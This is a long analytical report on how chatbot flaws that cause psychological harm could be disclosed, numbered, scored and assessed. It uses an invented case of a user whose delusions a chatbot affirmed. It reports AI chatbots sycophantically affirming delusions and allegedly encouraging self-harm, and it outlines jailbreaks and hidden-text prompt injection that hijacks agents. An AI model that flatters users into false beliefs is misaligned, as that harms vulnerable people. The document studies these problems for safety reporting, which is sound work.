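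The most ambitious part of the proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearing house for known flaws and developers' responses to them. Appel argues that the center is needed because flaws are often "transferable", meaning that systems with similar training data or designs tend to share them. If one chatbot agrees too readily with a deluded user, other developers have reason to test theirs for the same flaw.

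### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues turned much of this into software in 2026. Before building their reporting form, they surveyed 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and public AI incident databases. Only three accept anonymous reports. The number of fields ranges from seven to 53, and the categories differ so much that a report written for one organisation is hard to reuse for another. They found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same flaw. Anthropic, for example, asks finders to send a separate report to each affected company.

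The survey covers two OpenAI reporting forms. Security researchers use one on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs such programmes for companies, and the survey found processes there for sharing and publishing reports. Ordinary users have a form called Report Content, for which the survey found neither process. Report Content also collects fewer kinds of information than any other form in the survey, and it is the one a relative would be most likely to come across.

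Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 AI companies, security bodies, universities, incident databases and policy groups. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted detail. Academic researchers pointed out that sycophancy may look minor in one conversation and still be severe across a population, so the form now has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society. None of the 32 organisations was a hospital, clinicians' association or patients' organisation, which may matter when the form is used to report illness.

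FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers to questions 1 and 2 determine which further questions appear. A yes to question 3 stops the ordinary form and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. Everyone else has to complete about six fields and can complete up to 30. The categories of harm include psychological harm, and a reporter who does not know which model was involved can choose "unknown". An optional field for a session identifier would let the developer find the exact conversation in its logs, and the developer could then tell a reporter who has only a transcript which version of the model wrote it.

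The reporter can then download the report or send it to several recipients at once. The software suggests developers, coordinators and databases based on the reporter's answers. Most of this delivery did not yet work when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released the demo in July (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, the reporter got a file and a list of places to send it. The main evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

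### What developers accept now

Developers have been reluctant to treat a chatbot's replies as bugs. OpenAI told participants in its original bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting faults, that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked them to report these issues through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

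In March 2026 the company partly changed this by announcing a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for certain safety problems even if they are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Most of them concern agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. If hidden text on a web page can take over someone's agent, for example, the finder must show that the trick works at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, are out of scope, although OpenAI runs private campaigns on a few kinds, such as those involving biological risks. Any other flaw may qualify case by case if it opens a direct path to user harm and allows "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report of psychological harm could in principle qualify under this clause, but the clause keeps the word "discrete" from the older rules, and most such reports don't point to a discrete fix.

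Anthropic's bug bounty rules, published in May 2026, also exclude problems with what the model writes. People who find safety issues can email them to the company "with enough detail for us to replicate the issue", and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* make clear that ordinary users may write in too. Separately, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, which defeats the model's safeguards across a wide range of questions, but only if it extracts detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic offers no comparable reward for failures involving suicide or delusion.

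The company's safe harbour also fits this work badly. It protects people who follow the disclosure policy, which does not cover adversarial testing of models or problems with their replies. Anthropic may well take no action against someone who tests how Claude responds to a delusional user, but the policy does not guarantee this.

Google sends such reports furthest from its security staff. According to SecurityWeek, its reward programme for AI products excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues because the company does not consider a reward programme the right format for problems with content. Google instead asks people to report these problems through the product's feedback function, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. This channel is poorly suited to reporting delusions, because users who have come to believe something false may keep rating their conversations favourably,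 as Sharma and colleagues found with Claude.

### Filing Nora's case

Nora's chatbot has no real developer, so her sister can try each company's arrangements in turn.

| Channel | Could she file a report? | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| A safety bounty like OpenAI's | Yes, under the case-by-case clause | She cannot point to a discrete repair |
| A safety address like Anthropic's | Yes | The staff need enough detail to replicate six weeks of conversation |
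| Product feedback like Google's | Only from Nora's account | Feedback usually concerns one reply, and the harm built up over hundreds |
| FLARE-AI | Yes, as an incident | She has to deliver the report to most recipients herself |

She also isn't the kind of reporter most of these channels are meant for. She has never heard of a jailbreak, has run no tests, and wants an explanation more than a reward. The account belongs to Nora, who is in hospital and may be unable to consent to anything. A developer has good reason to hesitate before opening a patient's private conversations at the request of a relative, even a well-meaning one.

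Suppose the report gets past that, and an engineer tries to reproduce the problem. With the mail program, this takes a minute. With the chatbot, he can't just send Nora's messages again, because the model will reply differently and her later messages will then be responding to things it never wrote. He can instead load the original conversation up to some point in the third week and have the model write the next reply a hundred times. Say it affirms her belief about the train in five of them.

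Five per cent is far below the 50% that OpenAI requires for a hijacked agent. OpenAI does not apply that threshold to other flaws, but an engineer used to it might think the result hardly worth pursuing. But Nora talks to the chatbot on 42 nights. If each night carries a separate 5% chance of an affirming reply, the chance that she gets at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴², or about 88%. In real conversations the nights may not be independent, since an affirmation stays in the transcript and could make the next one more likely. Still, a flaw that rarely appears when an engineer tries to reproduce it can reach most of the people who use the chatbot every night.

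The engineer also needs the right version of the model, and the developer has updated it twice. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of an online service cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem on a model that the developer has since changed. A developer can solve this by archiving its old versions, but Nora's sister has no way to do so.

Cattell and colleagues note that repairing an AI flaw may require retraining the model, changing its design or redefining its purpose. For Nora's developer, the options might include training the chatbot to question strange beliefs more firmly, limiting the length of sessions, or looking for warning signs across several days. All of these would change the product for users who are well, and the developer would have to test whether they help users who are not. The developer may need months to tell whether the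 problem is fixed, and may never be able to. Project Zero's 30-day period starts when a patch comes out, so it would have no clear starting point. The 90-day deadline would still work because it runs out whether or not anyone can define a fix.

### An embargo without an attacker

If the developer accepts the report and asks Nora's sister to keep quiet for 90 days, it is not obvious whom her silence would protect. There is no attacker who needs to be kept from learning that the chatbot agrees with people too easily. Users of a faulty mail program can do little until the patch arrives, but families could use a warning about the chatbot at once. If Nora's sister had read that long nightly conversations can reinforce a delusion, she might have asked Nora about the chatbot in the third week, when there was still time to act.

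Security rules also support a shorter deadline here, since Nora was in hospital before anyone reported anything. Project Zero cuts its deadline to seven days when attackers are already harming people, and CERT/CC is also likely to publish sooner. In security, the deadline is shorter because attackers already know about the flaw. That reason doesn't quite carry over to Nora's case, but in both situations secrecy no longer prevents the harm.

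Project Zero also publishes the details of faults that vendors decline to fix. It gives them the status "WontFix" and treats them as ordinary bugs, which anyone may discuss. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot developer says that a model's behaviour is not the sort of bug its disclosure programme handles, it probably cannot fairly ask the finder to observe that programme's embargo.

Nora's sister still has reason to wait days, or perhaps weeks, before posting the transcript. The developer needs time to check whether she is right, because one conversation cannot show that the behaviour is common, and a false alarm could frighten people the chatbot isn't harming. She also has reason to remove private details, because the transcript could identify Nora. These reasons do not justify three months of silence about the problem itself.

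In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would try an option between silence and full publication. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, Project Zero publicly names the affected vendor and product and says when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. The trial is meant mainly for companies that build the vendor's component into their own products and often receive fixes late. It was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed vulnerabilities reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

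Early alerts could help in a similar way with chatbots, because many operators build companion or advice apps on a model that another company trained. They may not learn of a flaw in the model until their own users are in trouble. An alert for families, though, would need to give more than a product name and a date. It would have to describe the behaviour and when it appears, for instance that after several hundred messages the chatbot tends to accept a user's belief that they are being followed. That description seems unlikely to help anyone hurt someone.

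The case for secrecy is much stronger when the flaw is a prompt that defeats the safeguards against self-harm. A user in crisis might look for a way past the refusals, and someone who wanted to push another person towards suicide could use the same prompt. Anyone can paste a sentence into a chat window, so Project Zero's reassurance that a published fault still takes skill and money to exploit does not apply. If flaws are as transferable as Appel says, a prompt that one developer has blocked may still work on a competitor's chatbot. The exact wording should therefore stay private even after the first developer fixes the flaw, while a coordinator warns the others.

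Anthropic's programme for biological jailbreaks shows how such secrecy can go too far. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that bars them from revealing any jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, even one the company has already fixed. The same terms applied to self-harm could stop a finder from warning another developer whose users were still at risk. Secrecy also has practical limits because many jailbreaks end up on social media anyway, as Zhu and colleagues note.

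In any case, the argument applies only to the wording of the prompt, not to the fact that the safeguard fails. Parents who learn that a chatbot's protections against self-harm can be bypassed through conversation have reason to watch more closely, and they don't need to know how it is done. Nora's transcript contains no such prompt, since she was only describing what she thought was happening on the train.

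## Public numbers, severity scores and incident databases

If the developer of Nora's chatbot confirmed the flaw, a rival company, a psychiatrist and a regulator might all want to discuss it, and they would need a common way to identify it. Software security has a public catalogue of numbered vulnerabilities and a formula for rating their severity, but there is no equivalent of either for psychological harm from chatbots. Existing incident databases mostly collect news stories about events and contain little about the product involved.

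### What a CVE number identifies

A CVE number consists of a year and a serial number. CVE-2004-2761, for instance, refers to a cryptographic method that faster computers have made insecure. The number itself contains almost no information, but anyone who sees it in the maker's advisory, a scanning tool or a newspaper can look up the same record.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, allow many organisations to issue numbers, including software makers, researchers, coordinators and bug bounty companies. The maker of the faulty product usually gets the first chance to assign a number, but it can't keep a public vulnerability out of the catalogue by ignoring it. If the fault is already public and the maker refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, have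 another organisation number it within a further 72 hours.

A record must name at least one product that the vulnerability affects or may affect, give the vulnerability's type or cause, describe it in prose and link to a public document about it. It should also list the versions that fix the vulnerability. A hospital's IT staff can then use the record to check their machines without understanding how the attack works. Anyone can dispute a record, and the issuer can leave it in place but mark it as disputed and explain why. A similar label would suit chatbot cases, in which the family and the developer often disagree about the cause.

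The catalogue covers only technical security faults. Its rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see the information, integrity means that nobody has tampered with it, and availability means that the system works when people need it. The rules don't exclude AI, since issuers aren't allowed to base a decision solely on the type of technology. Hidden text that takes over a chatbot when it reads a web page could therefore get a number. Behaviour with no security impact should not get one, which would exclude Nora's case because her chatbot leaked no data, altered no files and never stopped working.

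The rules leave some room for doubtful cases. An issuer that cannot reach a clear decision should assign a number anyway, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus develops, the programme must consider changing its rules. But Nora's case is probably not doubtful enough, because it fails the first step of the definition. A prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards against self-harm comes closer, but the rules advise against assigning numbers to ways around detection methods that are "inherently imperfect", which fairly describes most such safeguards.

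### Funding and backlog

The catalogue depends on US government money, which it nearly lost in April 2025. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that a $57.8 million contract with MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme, expired that month. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, used an option to extend it for 11 months. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that the threat to the programme's funding prompted others to start setting up rival organisations.

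In January 2026 the CVE programme's board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to an article on longform.social. ThreatBeat's *CVE program funding secured easing fears of repeat crisis* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. That would make another funding crisis less likely, though the programme would still depend on a single government.

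The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has a more persistent problem keeping up with submissions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs it and adds details to CVE records, such as severity scores and lists of affected products. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). The staff processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

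Since 15 April 2026 the NVD has listed every record but promptly added details only to those that meet its priority criteria. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and it no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the issuer has supplied one. The assignment of numbers has kept up with the growth better than the analysis of records, probably because many organisations assign numbers while one agency did most of the analysis. A catalogue of psychological harms would likely run short of analysts much sooner, since they would need clinical judgement as well as technical skill.

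### Why the severity score is zero

CVSS rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Many organisations use version 3.1, in which the calculation starts from this expression:

1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. In the simplest case, where the damage stays within the part of the system that the faulty component controls, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* multiply the result by 6.42 to get the impact. They then add an exploitability figure, which is higher for easier attacks, and round the sum up to one decimal place.

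In the mail program from the first section, an attacker who hides code in a picture can read, change or delete everything the program can reach. All three losses are high, so the expression gives 1 − 0.44³, or about 0.915, and the impact is 5.87. The attack arrives over the internet and needs no password, but the user has to open the message, which makes exploitability 2.84. The total of 8.71 rounds up to 8.8, which is rated high.

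For Nora's chatbot, C, I and A are all 0. The expression gives 1 − (1 × 1 × 1) = 0, so the impact is 0. The equations set the whole score to 0 whenever the impact is 0, regardless of exploitability or how many users fell ill.

The score is zero because the formula has no term for what happens to a person, not because anyone has judged the harm to be trivial. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the NVD does not assess faults without any impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, because CVE should not contain them. The same page says that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk", so even a high score does not show how many people a vulnerability is likely to hurt.

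### What the newer safety ratings change

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, the current version, adds two ways to record danger to people. The product's maker can attach a safety rating, which does not affect the score. An organisation that uses the product can enter a safety value when it adapts the score to its own circumstances, and this value does change the score. The change mainly extends the system to industrial controls and connected devices, as SecurityWeek reported. A hospital could use the second value to raise the score of a fault that lets an attacker change the dose from an infusion pump.

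The safety value still depends on an attack. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* applies it when someone can be "predictably injured as a result of the vulnerability being exploited". Nobody exploited anything in Nora's case, and no one could have predicted her breakdown from a single reply. The maker's rating has only two substantive values, present and negligible. CERT/CC's *Safety* ties them to IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems.

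CERT/CC also has a more detailed scale, *Safety Impact*, which explicitly includes psychological harm. It is part of a method for deciding which vulnerabilities to repair first, and its levels are negligible, marginal, critical and catastrophic. Psychological harm counts as negligible if "multiple persons" need counselling or therapy, and as marginal if it is widespread across populations. For the two highest levels, the psychological entry is "N/A". A suicide could still be rated critical, because the scale lists loss of life under physical harm. A psychosis that makes one person lose her job and a year of her life has no obvious place on the scale. The scale's examples are only suggestive, so an assessor could depart from them, but they show how little security work has needed to think about this kind of injury.

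A scale built for chatbots would have to account for how ill a person becomes and for how long, how often the model shows the behaviour, and how many people are exposed to it. It would also need the chance that a bad reply makes someone ill, which is the hardest part to measure. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a million people a week tell a chatbot about a possible delusion and it affirms the belief of 5% of them, or 50,000 people. If one in 1,000 of them ends up in hospital as a result, the flaw causes 50 admissions a week. At one in 100,000, it causes one every two weeks. A developer can measure the 5% in tests, but measuring the chance of admission requires knowing what happened to users afterwards.

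Because a single score would conceal a hundredfold uncertainty, it seems better to publish separately the worst plausible outcome, the rate in tests and the number of people exposed, with a note on the strength of the evidence for a causal link. FLARE-AI's separate severity ratings for individuals and for society are a step in this direction.

### How editors build an incident record

The AI Incident Database catalogues events instead of flaws. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a single source, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of an event, usually about 500 characters long, with its own number. If ten newspapers cover a death and another covers the family's lawsuit a month later, the database should contain one incident with eleven reports.

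Before adding an incident, editors check for an existing entry and then apply five tests. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual or near harm, and adequate evidence. To test the causal role, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Adam Raine's family and OpenAI disagree about this, and a volunteer editor can't settle the question from a few news articles. The editors therefore record allegations without judging their truth, so "allegedly" and "reportedly" appear often in the entries.

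An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. In the earlier example of the user who sets out to confront his neighbours, his brother's phone call would meet this condition. If the chatbot had calmed him down instead, the event would usually not count, because a built-in safeguard had worked. This rule makes sense for an incident collection, but it excludes cases from which developers could learn which safeguards help.

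Hazards without a specific event go into a separate category, "issues", which includes studies that report a pattern without identifying individual cases. Editors also normally exclude model errors that never leave the laboratory from the list of incidents. A new event with the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm can become a "variant" of an existing incident. Atherton and McGregor advise against this label when the system is unknown in either case, and usually prefer "related incidents", a looser link that does not require the same system or cause. A missing model name therefore makes it harder to group an entry with others that have the same cause.

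*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found persistent uncertainty about their causes, the extent and severity of the harm, and the technical details of the systems. Even careful editors can only record this uncertainty, because the facts they lack are often in a company's logs or a patient's medical file.

### Three other collections

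The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories from around the world and classifies them as incidents or hazards. Each entry contains an AI-generated summary, an explanation of the label, and a warning not to take the contents as the OECD's official views. Automation lets the monitor cover far more news than a few editors could read, but it also means a story's emphasis can determine its classification.

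*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes two more collections. AIAAIC (the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository) includes public disputes as well as injuries. AVID (the AI Vulnerability Database) focuses on weaknesses in AI systems, so its aim is the closest of the four to CVE's. Both accept submissions from the public, filter them and publish the results, as the AI Incident Database does. Unlike a CVE issuer, neither has an established way to make a developer say which versions of its system are affected.

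CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, drawing on a March 2024 report, found that AI incident databases relied mainly on citizen reports, volunteer data entry and irregular donations. FLARE-AI can suggest such databases to people who file reports, which could bring in more submissions without adding people to check them.

### What the chatbot entries leave out

The AI Incident Database's Incident 1253 is based on OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in distress. The entry is dated 27 October 2025, the day OpenAI published the estimates, rather than the date of any harm. It also mentions news accounts of hospital stays, divorces and deaths, but treats none of them as the incident. It uses OpenAI's post both as evidence of the harm and as the company's response to it. Under the current guide, a statistic like this looks more like an issue than an incident. However, the editors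 created the entry about a year before this version of the guide, and they may depart from its defaults.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* combines several people's cases from March to June 2025. Eugene Torres reportedly followed ChatGPT's advice to misuse ketamine and isolate himself. Police reportedly killed Alexander Taylor in April, after he asked ChatGPT to reconnect him with an AI entity. Others were arrested or committed to psychiatric hospitals. The entry names GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot, but readers can't tell which person used which model. It also lists some of these models as developers, alongside OpenAI and Microsoft, although the guide now excludes products from that field. Splitting the entry would give each person's case the date, product and outcome that researchers need to compare the cases.

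Sophie Rottenberg's death has its own entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1190*. She died in February 2025, but the incident date is 18 August, when The New York Times published her mother's essay. The editors explain this choice in a note, but anyone who used the date field to check whether harm rose after a model update would place her death six months too late. The entry lists the product as ChatGPT, without a version.

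A lawsuit can make an incident record much fuller. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025), on Adam Raine, names GPT-4o and states that he began using it in late 2024, that conversations about suicide reportedly date from January 2025, and that there were reportedly earlier attempts in March. The database's entry on Zane Shamblin (AI Incident Database, 2025) draws on his family's lawsuit and a CNN investigation to trace his use of ChatGPT from October 2023 to July 2025. It also lists Shamblin, who died, as the person who "deployed" the system. The guide defines a deployer broadly enough to include users, but the word makes him look like the operator of the product that allegedly harmed him.

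The OECD's entries have more basic problems. *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (OECD, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London tested five chatbots on simulated patients with psychosis. Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini often reinforced delusions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 responded more safely. This is useful evidence of a flaw, but the monitor labels the study an incident on the grounds that Grok's use "has directly led to harm", even though the patients were simulated.

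OECD's *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits* records a general article about American mental health chatbots as an incident, though its summary includes no named product, person or date. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents* does the same with an article on the use of chatbots for therapy. A count of such entries would partly measure how often journalists cover the subject.

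| Entry | Single event? | Model | Length of use | Outcome | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident 1253 | No, weekly estimates and news accounts | ChatGPT, no version | "Prolonged" | Mixed, including deaths | OpenAI's own post |
| Incident 1106 | No, several people | Several, not matched to people | Not given | Mixed, including a death | None attached |
| Incident 1190 | Yes | ChatGPT, no version | "Sustained" | Death by suicide | None attached |
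| Incident 1192 | Yes | GPT-4o | From late 2024 to April 2025 | Death by suicide | OpenAI's statement on litigation |
| OECD entry on simulated psychosis | No, a laboratory test | Five chatbots, two with a version | Not given | No patient | None in the summary |
| OECD entry on US mental health chatbots | No, a general article | None named | Not given | Described only in general terms | None in the summary |

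The same event can also appear more than once. The monitor has two entries on Adam Raine's death. OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) is based on coverage of the lawsuit, and OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* is based on his mother's campaign for new laws. Conversely, OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) combines the chat logs of 19 users into one incident. Some entries are about identifiable people, such as OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), but a total that mixes them with general articles is not a count of people harmed.

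Searching by category is unreliable too. The AI Incident Database has a page for the tag *Vulnerable chatbot users*, which includes the entries on Raine and Rottenberg. Incident 1106 does not carry the tag, although it describes people who were committed to hospital. Atherton and McGregor warn that counts based on tags reflect current tagging practice and can change when editors revise old records.

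### Whether databases help anyone learn

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in AI with that in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, medicines and nuclear power. They regard databases such as the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and AVID as good first steps, but conclude that these databases lack support from the people who would need to use them and often lack the information needed to improve safety. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. By contrast, a US directory of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, dam engineers and professional organisations. Eight of the nine industries have reporting arrangements beyond independent databases.

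This comparison of institutions does not measure whether any AI developer changed a product after reading an entry, and nobody seems to have measured that. The gaps in the chatbot entries still support the conclusion. An engineer who reads Incident 1106 learns that chatbots may reinforce delusions, which the developer very likely knows already, but does not learn which model to test or how many messages into a conversation to test it. The entries are more useful to journalists, lawmakers and researchers who want to know what kinds of harm people have alleged.

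An incident database can capture more when several groups contribute to it, as they do in aviation. One study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reaching the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had also submitted. Combining reports matters even more for chatbot cases, because the developer knows which version was involved and a clinician may know the outcome. But a bird strike is far easier to recognise than a chatbot's part in a psychosis, so we should not expect AI databases to come near 91% even with full cooperation.

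Developers' responses could fill some of the gaps. The AI Incident Database's editors have assessed responses for what they leave out. In one example, about a Facebook influence campaign, they noted that the company had described how it removed accounts but not how it would prevent a recurrence. OpenAI's response in the Raine entry describes how the company approaches lawsuits, so an engineer at another company would learn very little about the model from it.

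When a maker announces a vulnerability but withholds the details, the practice of the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has been to assume the worst case and score it 10.0, according to NIST. This gives the maker a reason to explain why the fault is less serious. Chatbot developers have no comparable reason to supply details missing from an incident database, and a blank version field may even help a company facing a lawsuit.

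### Naming a flaw in a model that keeps changing

Numbering chatbot flaws the way CVE numbers software vulnerabilities would be of some help, even without a severity score. Chatbots run on the developer's computers, so users have no installed version to check, but CVE already has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Its records can also identify a product by date, so a family that knows only that the conversations took place in March could still find the right record.

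Deciding when two chatbots have the same flaw is harder. CVE assigns one number when products share the faulty code, and separate numbers when they don't or when the issuer is unsure. By analogy, a companion app built on a developer's model would share that model's number, while a competitor's model with the same tendency would get its own. A common type could link the two records, much as CVE records refer to a separate list of software weaknesses. For Nora's case, the type might be "affirms delusional beliefs in long conversations". Researchers could then see that several companies have the problem without assuming that one company's repair works for the others.

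An entry that names only "GPT-5" covers both the August 2025 version and the October update, which was more stable in long conversations. Giving each flaw one number, with a test result for every version, distinguishes models that behave differently and keeps the flaw's history in one record. A new number for each update would scatter that history across many records.

A repair may only make a bad reply rarer, so test results need careful interpretation. In the earlier example, Nora's chatbot affirmed her belief in five of 100 trials. If the next version does so in two of 100, chance alone could easily explain the difference. With 100 trials, five affirmations are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%, and two with a rate from about 0.2% to 7%. The engineer would need roughly 600 trials of each version to distinguish a real fall from 5% to 2% with reasonable confidence. The record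 should therefore give the number of trials along with the rate, and "fixed" should mean that the rate has fallen below a stated level.

### A record for Nora's case

Nora's case would need two linked records. The flaw record would describe the model's behaviour and could collect reports from other users, and the incident record would describe what happened to Nora. Separating them lets the developer confirm the behaviour without conceding that it made her ill. Like the rest of her case, the details below are invented.

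| Field | Entry | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaw record** | | |
| Behaviour | Affirms a user's belief that strangers are sending her coded messages | Nora's sister, from the transcript |
| Conditions | A long history of conversation on the same belief | Nora's sister, then the developer's tests |
| Versions | Version in use in week three: affected, 5 of 100 trials. Earlier and later versions: unknown | Developer |
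| Repair | None yet. Date and retest results to follow | Developer |
| **Incident record** | | |
| Person | Woman in her 30s, no known psychiatric history | Clinician, with consent |
| Length of use | Every night for six weeks | Transcript or account log |
| Outcome | Psychosis and admission to hospital. Later course unknown | Clinician |
| Other possible causes | Sleep, medicines and drug use not yet recorded | Clinician |
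| Chatbot's contribution | Possible, not yet assessed | Independent assessor |
| Developer's response | Received the report, no findings yet | Developer |

Marking a version as "unknown" is more useful than leaving the field blank because it shows that the version still needs testing. Under CVE's rules, an issuer can already list a product as possibly affected, but should then settle its status within a reasonable time.

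Both kinds of catalogue also require a public source. A CVE record has to link to one, and the AI Incident Database records only allegations that someone has already made in public. Its editors can accept a first-hand social media post when there is no better evidence, so Nora's sister could get the case into the database by writing about it online. But that would expose Nora's illness when Nora may be too unwell to agree. A notice from the developer about the model's behaviour would be enough for the flaw record, and it would not need to mention Nora.

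## Judging cause and finding patterns: the methods of drug safety

The record of Nora's case lists the chatbot's contribution as "Possible, not yet assessed". Drug regulators receive millions of reports a year that start out much the same way, and they have two methods for analysing them. Causality assessment is a structured judgement of how likely it is that a product contributed to one person's adverse event. Signal detection is the search for patterns across many reports.

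### Reporting on suspicion

British patients and doctors can report suspected side effects through the Yellow Card scheme, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs. They need only suspect that a medicine caused the reaction, according to the MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*. For established medicines, the agency wants reports of all serious suspected reactions, even well-known ones. For medicines under additional monitoring, it wants reports of every suspected reaction, however minor. These medicines are mostly new, and their leaflets carry an inverted black triangle, which does not mean the medicine is unsafe. A developer could mark a newly released model in the same way for its first few months, when nobody yet knows how it behaves with people who are unwell.

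The scheme also covers medical devices, and MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* includes software, apps and AI among them. It does not clearly cover a general-purpose chatbot that is not sold as a medical device.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long kept drug reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In March 2026, it began moving FAERS and its other reporting systems into a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. According to the FDA, the old systems took in about 6 million reports a year across seven databases. The new platform publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch did not change what companies have to submit.

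Patients and doctors choose whether to report, but drug companies must. Under the US rule, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, an event counts "whether or not considered drug related", and a company can report an event while denying that the drug caused it. The company has 15 calendar days to forward any event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital admissions and lasting disability, and may also include the development of drug dependency. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer form of it. The company sends all other events in batches, quarterly for the first three years and then yearly.

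Nora's psychosis would count as serious because she was admitted to hospital. It is harder to say whether it was unexpected, because chatbots have no equivalent of a drug label. If the developer had already warned publicly that long conversations can reinforce delusions, the report of her case might wait for the next quarterly batch.

A developer would also need to know when the 15 days begin. For a drug company, they begin when it first receives the information, usually in a letter, a call or a journal article. A chatbot developer may have automatically flagged the conversation weeks before anyone writes to it. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate implied that about 560,000 users a week showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, so if every flag counted as a report, one company would exceed the FDA's yearly total in eleven weeks. A workable rule would have to require more than a flag, such as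 a hospital admission that someone has reported to the company.

A few reports are sometimes enough to justify changing a product's label. FDA's *The Public's Stake in Adverse Event Reporting* describes how the agency received four reports of a serious bone marrow condition within four months of approving the antibiotic linezolid in 2000, and the label changed. A single report of paralysis after rib surgery led to a label change for a product used to stop bleeding, which turned out to swell and press on the spinal cord. These reports were persuasive because the events were rare and followed soon after treatment. Psychosis and suicide occur every day among people who have never used a chatbot, so four reports of either in chatbot users would be little evidence that the chatbot was the cause.

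### Judging a single case

The most widely used scheme for judging single cases comes from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a Swedish institute that works with the World Health Organization. *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* sets out the scheme's six categories. An assessor usually starts with "possible" or "probable", checks the criteria, and moves up or down if the case looks stronger or weaker.

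| Category | Main criteria for a drug | When Nora's case would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, a plausible response to stopping, and a specific, recognised kind of event. Return on resuming, if needed | Never, because psychosis is not specific to chatbots |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, a reasonable response to stopping | Her doctors rule out other causes, and she recovers as one would expect after stopping |
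| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another cause could also explain the event | On what her family and doctors know now |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other causes are plausible | Her sister finds a diary with the same belief from the previous winter |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data, or is already examining them | Her doctors are waiting for a drug test |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | The transcript is lost and Nora remembers little |

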